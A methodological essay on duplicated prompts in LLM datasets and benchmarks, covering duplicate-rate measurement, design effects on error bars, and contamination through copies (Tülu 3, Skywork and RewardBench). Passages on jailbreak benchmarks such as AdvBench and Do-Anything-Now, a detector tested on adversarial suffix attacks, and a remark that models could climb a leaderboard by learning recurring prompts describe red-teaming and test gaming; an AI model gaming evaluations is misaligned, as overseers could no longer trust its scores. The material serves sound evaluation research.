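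LMSYS-Chat-1M contains repetition that looks automated. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) reports almost 1,000 copies of the prompt "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt". The researchers wanted to study people who typed their own messages, so they tried to remove conversations started by scripts. They dropped conversations whose opening message appeared more than three times or had the same first or last 25 characters as another opening message. This reduced 777,000 English conversations to 295,000.

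Schneider and colleagues' filter is too broad for the 62% reduction to serve as a duplicate rate or as an estimate of how often people copy prompts. "Write a short story about" is exactly 25 characters long, so the rule would match a request for a story about a dragon with one for a story about a lighthouse. It would also remove common greetings, even if a different person typed each one. The researchers had reason to filter aggressively, because automated messages would have distorted their study of how people talk to chatbots.

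Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same log to build *FactBench*, a benchmark of factual accuracy. After cleaning the English opening messages, they had a similar number of different prompts, 294,333. This does not confirm a duplicate rate of 62%, because cleaning can remove prompts for reasons other than repetition.

How they chose the benchmark's 1,000 prompts may matter more. They grouped the prompts by topic and discarded the 48.5% that did not fit any group, to exclude very specific requests. They then favoured prompts that would apply to many users and interest a broad audience. Other people are more likely to have typed such prompts too. As with popular skills, a sensible way of choosing test items may favour those that recur elsewhere.

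### Why prompts repeat

Tutorials are a likely source of the largest groups in application code. Developers who follow a tutorial often copy its code, including the prompt, and may publish the result as a practice project. The prompt with 580 copies fits this explanation because it would work in almost any program that answers questions about a document. Basmov and colleagues did not trace its origin and leave the reasons for reuse to future research. Example code in a library's documentation could have the same effect.

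Maintainers of prompt and skill lists also copy from one another. Sha and colleagues found the same skill for editing PowerPoint files in 41 repositories, which they attribute to people forking a popular skill into their own collections. Naming each prompt's author would help maintainers notice when two lists share a source, but only 5 of the 67 prompt collections studied by Li and colleagues named any, and those names were hard to verify. Long lists can also accumulate internal duplicates if contributors add prompts without checking what is already there.

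Some identical files contain no real instructions. Programs that set up new projects often create placeholder files for developers to fill in, and developers sometimes publish them unchanged. Sha and colleagues found copies of one that still contained the words "Insert overview text here". Such files increase the duplicate count but are of little concern for contamination, because no sensible benchmark would include them.

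Revising or forking a skill creates near-duplicates that exact matching misses. One pair differed only in version number and date and had an estimated Jaccard similarity of 0.83. In another pair, a fork extended the original skill's list of capabilities, and the similarity was about 0.90. Either pair could contaminate an evaluation if one version were in the benchmark and the other in training data, since nearly all the instructions are the same.

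Automation can repeat a prompt many times without anyone deciding to copy it. Schneider and colleagues inferred that scripts produced many of the repeated prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although people following the same online tip could produce a similar pattern. Ling and colleagues suggest that automated publishing is one reason some skill names appear more than 100 times. The marketplace they studied grew from 2,179 to 40,285 skills in 20 days, with 8,857 added on a single day. Bulk publishing could explain this growth, but public interest in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses skills, also surged at the time.

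Of these causes, tutorials and shared lists probably matter most for contamination because they spread usable prompts across repositories with different owners, as in the chemistry tutor example. A script that sends one message 1,000 times creates more copies, but they all end up in the same log.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The table gives the main figure from each study. Rates marked "have a match" include the originals, unlike the surplus rates. The figures for the two chat logs are the shares of conversations the researchers removed.

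| Study | Collection | What counts as a match | Rate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 24,800 prompts from libraries | Identical text | 5.7% or 10.1% surplus | Eight repositories hold 90.8% of the prompts |
| Basmov and colleagues | 85,209 prompts from code | Identical text | 32% surplus | The total excludes exact repeats within a file |
| Pister and colleagues | 118,862 prompts from code | Identical text after tidying the code's layout | 48% surplus | Some prompts may count twice, and many are fragments |
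| Ling and colleagues | 40,285 skill listings | Same name after normalising | 46.3% have a match | Skills with the same name can have different text |
| Liu and colleagues | 224,270 skills | Same text after normalising | At most 21.6% surplus | Filters for length and language affect the total |
| Sha and colleagues | 102,373 public skills | 5-gram similarity of at least 0.8 | 24% have a match | The rate includes edited copies |
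| *Flipping the Dialogue* | 478,498 WildChat conversations | Frequent 7-grams, inspected by hand | 19.7% removed | One template may account for most of the matches |
| Schneider and colleagues | 777,000 LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | Repeated message, or same first or last 25 characters | 62% removed | The rule also matches unrelated requests |

Exact matching also compares different things in code and in chat logs. Prompt templates in code usually still have empty slots, so two programs with the same template match even if one handles legal contracts and the other handles recipes. In a chat log, the slots are filled in, so exact matching would miss the repetition.

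Sample size also affects the rate, even when two studies use the same definition. Suppose that every prompt on GitHub exists in exactly two copies, so that half of all prompts are surplus. If a researcher collects a random fraction f of these copies, each one's duplicate is also in the sample with probability f, so the expected surplus is f/2, or only 5% for a 10% sample. Li and colleagues covered 92 repositories, while Basmov and colleagues searched more than 50,000. Part of the gap between their results may therefore come from sample size rather than from how often people copy the two kinds of prompt.

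A careful benchmark builder removes duplicates before choosing prompts, so the share of different prompts that have at least one copy elsewhere is more relevant than the share of surplus copies. In the data from Basmov and colleagues, 14% of the different prompts (8,169 of 57,640) have such a copy. In the libraries that Li and colleagues studied, the share is about 5% whether or not "instances" include originals, as long as few prompts belong to both the internal and external sets. Both figures count only identical copies within the researchers' own samples, so the share with a close copy somewhere in public is probably higher.

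## What repeated prompts do to a benchmark's score and error bars

Repeated prompts can distort a benchmark's results even if none of the tested models were trained on them. A score is usually an average over all the items, so a prompt that appears ten times counts ten times. Copies also make a test look larger than it is, so researchers report error bars that are too narrow.

### Extra weight

Suppose a benchmark has 100 different prompts and a model passes 70 of them, for a score of 70%. If the builders add 20 copies of one prompt that the model fails, it passes 70 of 120 items and its score drops to 58.3%. If they instead add 20 copies of a prompt that it passes, its score rises to 75%, although the model is equally capable in all three cases.

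The size of the shift depends on whether the copied prompts are harder or easier than the rest. If m is the number of times each prompt appears and s is the model's score on it, then

score with copies = score without copies + Cov(m, s) / m̄,

where m̄ is the average of m. The covariance, Cov(m, s), is negative if the model does worse on heavily copied prompts. In the first example it is −0.14 and m̄ is 1.2, so the score falls by 11.7 points. If copying has nothing to do with difficulty, the covariance is zero on average. But when only a few prompts have many copies, chance can still move the score a long way.

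*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checks its own 200 safety queries for near-duplicates. It finds 38 surplus copies, leaving 162 different queries, and argues that the copies do not shift the average result "in expectation". That might not hold for this set, because all 38 copies come from ProtocolQA, one of its four sources. Removing them would reduce ProtocolQA's share of the queries from 33% to 17%, which would change the average if models perform differently on ProtocolQA than on the other three sources.

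### False precision

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of those its builders could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large these differences typically are. For n independent pass-or-fail prompts with a pass rate of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 prompts and a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. Researchers often report a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 66% to 74%.

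Suppose the 500 items are 100 prompts with five copies each. If the model gets the same result on every copy of a prompt, four of the five copies add no information. The standard error is then 4.6 points, as it would be for 100 prompts, and the interval runs from 61% to 79%.

Often the truth is somewhere in between, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. Statisticians describe how alike the results within a group are with the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 1 if all copies of a prompt get the same result, and 0 if their results are no more alike than those of unrelated prompts. For groups of m copies,

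design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This follows from the variance of one group's total score, which has m terms of σ², one for each item, and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different items. These sum to mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], while the total for m independent items would have a variance of mσ². The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is therefore the factor by which copying increases the variance. The standard error increases by the square root of that factor, and the effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. The table applies these formulas to the 500 items in groups of five.

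| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |
| 1/3 | 2.3 | 214 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 4.6 points |

The middle row comes from an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models. Miller assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between repeated answers to the same question averages 1/6, so ρ = (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3.

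Measured values of the correlation ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Its ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. The 20 answers came from four different models, which probably made them less alike than 20 answers from one model would be. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examined a security evaluation of AI agents with 10,200 rows of results. Identical inputs always produced identical outputs, so ρ was 1. The rows came from only 180 different requests, counting the same request to two models as two, and those requests came from 15 tasks.

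When groups differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average size for m. With duplicates, the average can be far too small, because most prompts have no copies and a few have many. In *FUSE* the average group has 1.23 queries. If ρ is 1, this implies that the intervals are too narrow by a factor of √1.23 = 1.11, which is the figure *FUSE* reports. But one group has 12 queries and another has 9, and these groups have far more influence than the rest on a score averaged over all 200 queries. The correct replacement for m is Σm²/n, the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of items. Here it is 2.43, so the intervals are too narrow by a factor of √2.43 = 1.56 if ρ is 1. A factor of 1.11 would be right only if ρ were about 0.16.

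### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by calculating a clustered standard error directly from the scores. Miller gives the formula

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. If both items score above the average, or both below, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If results within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

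Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. MGSM is the closest of the three to a set of duplicates, since it contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of a problem. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions, so that readers can see how much independent material a test contains.

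Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals for grouped questions by how often the intervals contained the true value. Only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate was accurate at every sample size. In the extreme case where all the items are copies of one prompt, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is approximately zero too. The score then looks perfectly precise, even though it gives almost no information about performance on other prompts.

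To compare two models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each prompt. A prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out. *Who Gets Named* warns that applying the ordinary design effect to such a comparison would correct in the wrong direction. Copies still matter because they repeat the same difference between the models, so Miller's guide includes a version of the clustered formula for differences.

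In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that asks which repair suits a faulty machine, with 5,180 of its questions generated from just 118 rules written by engineers. They tested whether chance could explain the gap between the two best models. The probability of a gap at least that large between equally good models was 15% when they treated every question as independent, but 51% when they treated all questions from the same rule as one unit. Neither result justifies naming a winner, but treating the questions as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

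De Silva and colleagues may have overcorrected elsewhere. They estimate ρ at 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of 130. If the correlation were that high, models would pass nearly all or nearly none of the questions on most rules, but only about 19% of rules had a pass rate of 10% or less or 90% or more. The intervals they calculated from the rules are 3.2 times as wide as those from the questions, which implies a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample of about 500. This smaller correction fits their data better, and they describe the larger one as a looser bound.

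### Repetition in safety tests

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests, generated by a language model, that researchers use to test whether other models refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) checked all of AdvBench for semantic duplicates, partly by hand, and counted only 58 different harmful behaviours, an average of about nine requests for each.

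The repetition gives some subjects too much weight. A model that refused everything except the bomb requests would fail 4.6% of AdvBench, but only 1.7% if those requests counted as one of the 58 behaviours and each behaviour had equal weight. The extra weight reflects what the model that wrote the requests tended to produce, not what attackers want.

The effect on precision is less certain, because a model may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another. Mazeika and colleagues agree that different wordings can be informative, but exclude them because they regard rewording as part of an attacker's method and want the benchmark to supply only the underlying behaviours. To avoid this kind of repetition in three newer benchmarks, Mazeika and colleagues assembled 510 unique behaviours, Souly and colleagues checked that their 313 prompts were distinct, and Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues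 (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, did the same for 100 behaviours after noting that many existing datasets contain duplicates. Chao and colleagues took 18% of their behaviours from AdvBench, so a repetitive source can still be useful if researchers select from it carefully.

Repetition matters most when a model passes every item. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many prompts a safety test needs for a perfect result to mean much. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, the probability that it passes n independent prompts is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 prompts, so Kaur considers AdvBench's 520 sufficient for harms this common.

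But the calculation assumes that the trials are approximately independent. With 58 independent requests, the same model would have a 56% chance of a perfect result. AdvBench's effective size is probably between 58 and 520, since its rewordings are not exact copies. If its requests formed equal groups of nine, a correlation of just 0.1 within each group would reduce the effective size to about 290, slightly below the number Kaur requires.

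A more extreme case comes from research on detectors, programs that try to recognise attacks on a model. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) re-examined a detector called MTK using its developers' released test data. In one set of attacks, every prompt contained the same underlying harmful request, followed by a varying suffix, a string of text meant to make the model comply. Tehabsim and colleagues rebuilt the set with 850 different requests from two collections, 520 from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI.

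The table compares MTK's results on 500 of the original prompts with those on the rebuilt set, at a setting meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt.

| Model protected | Detected, one request | Detected, 850 requests | AUROC, one request | AUROC, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.942 | 0.940 |
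| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.918 | 0.851 |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.850 | 0.745 |

The detection rates barely changed, so the repetition had not produced a false conclusion about how many of these attacks MTK catches. The likely reason is that the original set varied the suffixes, which mattered more than the requests, at least for the two Llama models. On those models, MTK detected over 90% of the same requests once the researchers removed the suffixes. However, AUROC fell substantially for Llama-3 and Vicuna, and the researchers had to test other requests to find out which results would hold.

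Even the rebuilt set repeats many behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 behaviours in the 520 requests from AdvBench, so the set's 850 requests cover at most 388.

### When copies reflect real use

If a benchmark is meant to estimate how well a model serves its users, it should keep repeated prompts in proportion to how often users send them. If 5% of the messages to a chatbot are requests to fix grammar, then grammar should make up 5% of the score. Removing the repeats would give a common request the same weight as a rare one, so the score would no longer reflect users' overall experience.

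The ordinary standard error can be correct even when prompts repeat. If a researcher draws 500 messages at random from a chatbot's log and 30 of them are identical, those 30 are still independent draws, and they show that the message is common. The design effect applies when copies enter the dataset together, as when a builder downloads a list that contains the same prompt five times. Two files with the same prompts can therefore need different error bars, depending on how the researchers collected them.

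This argument doesn't justify keeping all 580 copies of the question-answering prompt in Basmov and colleagues' collection. Each copy shows only that the prompt is in another file on GitHub, not how often anyone runs the program. Many copies may be in practice projects that their developers ran a few times and abandoned, while a prompt that appears once could serve a million customers. To weight prompts by use, a researcher would need records of how often each program sends its prompt. The prompt is also a template, so running it 580 times with the same document would be a poor test of what users see. It would be better to count the template once and average the results over many documents and questions.

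Extra weight is much easier to justify for a greeting that thousands of people type, because each copy is a separate use. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 comparisons between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena and found that about 2.1% of the prompts, or roughly 7,500, were some version of "hi". A model that answers greetings with a long lecture would annoy these people, and a measure of user satisfaction should reflect that.

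Chatbot Arena limits greetings in its rankings. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) explain in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* that many first-time users start with "hello", which makes greetings too prominent. They kept at most 25 occurrences of each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, which removed 8.6% of the votes. This is reasonable for a ranking of ability, since almost any model can answer "hello", but the effect is probably modest. If one model led another by 10 points on other prompts and they tied on the removed votes, including those votes would reduce the lead to 9.1 points.

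How often a prompt appears in a log also depends on why people use the service. Arena found that many repeats were trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", which became more common when a new model came out. People comparing models have a reason to ask this that ordinary users don't. Other repeats came from one person submitting the same prompt several times in a day to see more models. These repeats aren't independent, so a researcher who keeps them should group them by user when calculating standard errors.

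Keeping popular prompts creates another problem if developers can see which ones recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found high rates of repetition in Chatbot Arena's prompts, both within and between months, and warns that models could rank higher by learning these patterns.

### Choosing the weights

A benchmark that measures ability should count each distinct prompt once. Its builders can do this without deleting copies by averaging the model's results on all copies of a prompt and counting the average as one item. In the opening example, this restores the score to 70%, and the extra answers reduce random variation. The same approach suits tests of whether a model refuses a wide range of harmful requests, because an attacker can choose a rare request as easily as a common one.

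Weighting prompts by frequency is appropriate for predicting a service's average performance if the frequencies come from a representative sample of its use. Counts of copies in a repository, marketplace or generated dataset do not meet this condition. Estimates of how many harmful replies a service will produce should also use real frequencies, because a small failure rate on a common request can cause more harm than a large failure rate on a rare one.

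If a benchmark has to serve both purposes, its builders can publish both scores, as De Silva and colleagues do for *DiagnosticIQ*. In that benchmark, 58% of the questions concern air handling units, an imbalance they kept on purpose because these are the most common machines at most sites. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% when every question counted equally and 75.3% when every type of machine, and every rule within a type, counted equally. It came first either way, but the runner-up was Gemini 3.1 Pro when questions were weighted equally and GPT-5.4 when machine types and rules were.

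## How a test prompt reaches training data through its copies

A model can train on a benchmark's prompts even if its developers never download the benchmark, because their training data may include copies from elsewhere. A copy may come from a source that the benchmark's builders also used, an older dataset included in a larger one, a web page, or a language model that reproduces existing prompts when asked for new ones. Checks of public training data have found thousands of matching prompts in some datasets and almost none in others.

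### Shared sources

The chemistry tutor prompt reached both a benchmark and a training set because two teams collected prompts from GitHub. Prompts can also reach both through a chat log. The prompts in FactBench, the benchmark of factual accuracy described earlier, come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so anyone who trains on the whole log also trains on FactBench's prompts.

Test questions also enter chat logs when people paste them into a chatbot. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared public training datasets with the benchmarks they planned to use on their own models. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a chat log, contained matches for 8.9% of the problems in GSM8K (school mathematics), 10.3% of MMLU (exam questions) and 17.7% of HumanEval (programming). These benchmarks are older than the chatbots in the log, so their builders can't have taken the questions from it. Users were most likely testing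 the chatbots, although they may have copied some exam questions from websites that the benchmark builders had also used.

The overlap was greatest for jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. LMSYS-Chat-1M contained matches for 75.0% of the prompts in the JailbreakTrigger test set and 90.3% of those in Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online. People share jailbreaks that work, so researchers who collect jailbreaks and companies that log conversations are likely to end up with the same text.

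### Merged datasets

When someone merges several datasets and publishes the result under a new name, the new dataset includes any test items they contained. Developers who download UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset, see only that name, but it combines prompts from FalseQA, UltraChat, Evol-Instruct and FLAN v2, and FLAN v2 is itself a compilation of older language tasks.

Lambert and colleagues had to trace the parts of combined datasets by hand to check their licences. They rejected ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared online, because those users had not agreed to the use of their conversations for training. They then found ShareGPT prompts in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Excluding only the dataset named ShareGPT would have left these prompts in their data. Likewise, excluding a test set by name leaves in any copies of its items that other datasets contain.

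The label on part of a dataset can also mislead, because someone who repackages a benchmark's questions may ignore its division into training and test parts. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that paraphrased material derived from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, entered the training data of a model called Soofi S. The developers had been choosing parts of datasets by name. They now check each part against a list of permitted ones drawn from the dataset's original publication.

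### Web crawls

Most pretraining text comes from crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. If a researcher quotes twenty test prompts in a blog post, a crawler may save the post. The post is well written, so it passes the usual quality filters, and nothing in its address shows that it contains part of a benchmark.

For many benchmarks, this seems to affect few items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched for 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks in samples of up to a million documents from each of four web datasets, counting a shared run of 13 words as a match. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items had a match in any sample. The full datasets are much larger, so they probably contain more matches, and a 13-word rule would miss most paraphrases.

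Some newer filters could make copies of test prompts more likely to reach training data. For *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) compared about a million web documents with the training questions of nine benchmarks, including MMLU. They used the 10% of documents most similar to any question as examples of good text and trained a fast filter to find more like them. A page that passes either this filter or a second one enters their dataset. They used no test questions, but a benchmark's test questions usually resemble its training questions, so a page that quotes test questions would probably score well. Developers who select pages this way have more reason to search the selected pages for test questions.

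### Prompts written by models

Developers often use a language model to write training prompts because this is cheaper than paying people. A model trained on a test prompt may reproduce it, and the copy looks like new material unrelated to the benchmark.

The risk is probably greatest when the model gets little guidance. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used several datasets produced by the Magpie method, which gives a chatbot only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The chatbot writes a message that a user might plausibly send, then answers it. Prompts that were common in its training are among the most plausible messages for it to write. One Magpie dataset turned out to contain thousands of prompts that matched a benchmark.

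More specific requests can produce less familiar prompts. Lambert and colleagues gave their model one of about 250,000 character descriptions, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked for a problem from that person's perspective. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) specified tasks for AI agents along nine dimensions, including subject, required skills and difficulty. The 13,565 tasks their model generated shared no run of 13 words with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, or with a smaller version of it. Some tasks might still ask for the same thing in different words.

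### Why excluding the benchmark itself is not enough

The simplest precaution is to exclude the benchmark's web address, repository or dataset name. This removes the original file but misses copies on blogs or in merged datasets, which have different addresses or names. To find those, a developer has to search the training data for the text of the test prompts.

The number of copies determines how much this matters. Suppose that a test prompt has k copies besides the original, and that a developer collects each of them with probability q. If these events are independent, the developer gets at least one copy with probability

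P = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

If q is 1%, a prompt with one other copy reaches the training data 1% of the time. The most common prompt in Basmov and colleagues' GitHub collection had 579 other copies, so it would reach the training data 99.7% of the time. Excluding the original works well for a prompt that nobody has copied, and most of the distinct prompts in that collection had no identical copy there.

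Deduplication would still leave one copy of each prompt, and a search for the exact text can miss related material. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing the original questions can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the Soofi S case is an example.

### How the Tülu 3 team looked for copies

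Lambert and colleagues made the Tülu 3 models in 2024 by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Before training, they searched their data for prompts that matched their evaluations. They compared only the prompts and, in longer conversations, the user's messages, because developers often replace a dataset's responses with new ones from a stronger model. A copied test item may therefore keep its prompt but have a different response.

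Their rule works on tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads:

1. Take a test item and a training prompt, and find every run of eight tokens that occurs in both.
2. Mark each token of the test item that belongs to at least one of these runs.
3. If more than 50% of the test item's tokens are marked, the item overlaps with that training prompt.
4. If a dataset's prompts overlap with more than 2% of the items in any one evaluation, treat the dataset as contaminated.

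The tutor prompt shows how much a copy can be edited before the rule misses it. The prompt has 17 words, each counted here as one token for simplicity. If a training prompt has "physics" in place of "chemistry", 13 of the 17 tokens (76%) are still marked, so the rule catches a copy that a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 would miss. If "guiding" also becomes "short", only eight tokens (47%) are marked, and the rule misses the copy. It always misses copies of test prompts that have fewer than eight tokens.

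Lambert and colleagues also tried matching whole prompts and comparing embeddings. They rejected embeddings because they found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt that was merely similar. N-gram matching gave the most useful results, and even caught maths problems that differed only in their numbers.

They dropped any dataset contaminated with an evaluation they had set aside for the end of the project. When a dataset matched an evaluation they were using during development, they dropped the whole dataset if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts. The table shows four datasets that they cleaned and kept.

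| Training dataset | Share of test items with a match | Share of the dataset removed |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with GPT-4) | Do-Anything-Now 54.0%, JailbreakTrigger 9.0% | 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now 39.7%, JailbreakTrigger 19.0% | 1.1% |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest 8.2%, HarmBench 6.3% | 0.7% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH 18.2% | 11.3% |

The percentages in the last two columns can differ greatly. In WildGuardMix, about one prompt in ninety was enough to cover 39.7% of a test. A developer who looked only at the share of training data affected might think the overlap too small to matter. Among the datasets that were kept, Evol CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, had the highest coverage, matching 70.7% of HumanEval before cleaning.

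The matching rule also matches problems with different numbers, so the 18.2% for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, is not the share of problems that were copied. The published list includes only overlaps above 5%, so it would omit a dataset that matched 3% of an evaluation, even though that would break the team's own 2% rule.

The team left out four listed datasets entirely: LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, the second release of OpenAssistant, and DaringAnteater, which matched 30.7% of MATH. Lambert and colleagues advise anyone who trains on real conversations to decontaminate them first.

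Comparing only users' messages could be a serious limitation for prompts like the chemistry tutor. A training example may store a standing instruction separately from what the user types, so the search might never examine it. The search also covered only the data the team added, so it could not remove anything Llama 3.1 had already learned from Meta's data.

### RewardBench prompts in the Skywork data

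A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train other models. RewardBench is a benchmark of 2,985 items for testing reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model is right if it gives the better response a higher score.

In 2024, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained two reward models on version 0.1 of their Skywork dataset. The dataset contained 81,973 pairs of responses drawn from seven public datasets, with the better response in each pair labeled. The larger model ranked first on RewardBench. While the researchers were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts from one of the seven datasets, Magpie Ultra, might match prompts in the benchmark.

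Nobody has established the cause, but the RewardBench team suspects that Llama 3.1 405B, which generated Magpie Ultra, had trained on these prompts. This could have happened even if RewardBench itself was not in the training data, because RewardBench took its items from other collections, some of which contain prompts from popular training datasets such as Alpaca. Some prompts may therefore have been training data before they became test items.

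Liu, Zeng and colleagues then counted the matches with the RewardBench team's script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words. They removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the rest as version 0.2. They also checked two other datasets that developers often use to train reward models.

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
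| Skywork version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. The 4,957 removed prompts matched at most 673 test prompts, so most of them must have matched the same test prompts as other training prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues consider the remaining matches likely to be harmless. Some may just be common phrases, because seven words is a short run.

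Retraining on version 0.2 raised the average score by 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one, though it should have lowered the scores if the copies had inflated them. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. For the smaller model, every category except Chat improved. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report this result without limiting it to the smaller model, but the larger one gained slightly in Chat and lost 1.5 points in Chat Hard, which contains trickier conversations.

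They examined the removed prompts and saw no obvious difference from the others. They hypothesize that many of the removed pairs taught preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. This is plausible because the pairs shared only their prompts with the benchmark. Llama had generated new responses, and another reward model had picked the preferred one in each pair.

Other explanations are possible. The original models trained for a fixed two passes through the data, whereas the team used a validation set to decide when to stop the retraining. The smaller model was also built on Llama 3.1 8B, which may have been trained on the same prompts as the larger Llama model. Removing those prompts from the Skywork data would not undo that.

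Later results suggest that much of the improvement was due to chance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested all four models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2.

| Model | Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Version 0.1 | 92.5 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Version 0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
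| Gemma 2 27B | Version 0.1 | 93.8 | 75.8 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Version 0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 71.2 |

Both models did slightly worse on RewardBench 2 after the cleaning. On average across the seven benchmarks, one got worse and the other got better. The cleaning had no consistent effect, so the experiment is weak evidence that removing copied prompts improves a reward model.

RewardBench 2 uses new human-written prompts instead of reusing prompts from other benchmarks. New prompts protect a benchmark only until people start copying them. Existing reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. This drop does not measure how much copies had inflated the old scores, because the new test is also harder.

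Other tests of reward models still commonly reuse prompts. RM-Bench, for instance, takes prompts from HumanEval, MATH and AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. A copy of a HumanEval problem in the training data could therefore affect scores on both HumanEval and RM-Bench.

The Skywork team's next dataset drew on more than 40 public sources, so copies of test prompts could enter it in many more ways. The team started from version 0.2 and added Preference 700K, among other sources. This time they removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a test prompt, though about 23% of the flagged pairs shared only common phrases. They then searched both prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five words, used a language model to discard false matches, and found no further contamination.

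One dataset can affect many models on a leaderboard. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Exact copies still turn up in recent training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that a dataset used late in the training of the Allen Institute's Olmo models contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported their models' scores on that benchmark. They decontaminate some of their data, so a check at one stage of training can leave copies at another.

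The same audit also covered semantic duplicates, using a method that avoids the problem Lambert and colleagues had with embeddings. The researchers used embeddings only to find the 100 training examples most similar to each test item, then checked whether any of them posed the same task. They did this for MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for competition problems from the website Codeforces. Most test items had at least one semantic duplicate, even though such duplicates were rare in the training data as a whole. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds because there are probably more duplicates beyond the first 100 candidates.

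Some of these matches may be coincidences rather than copies, especially among basic Python exercises. A model might benefit from either kind of match, but excluding copies of the benchmark would not remove the coincidental ones.

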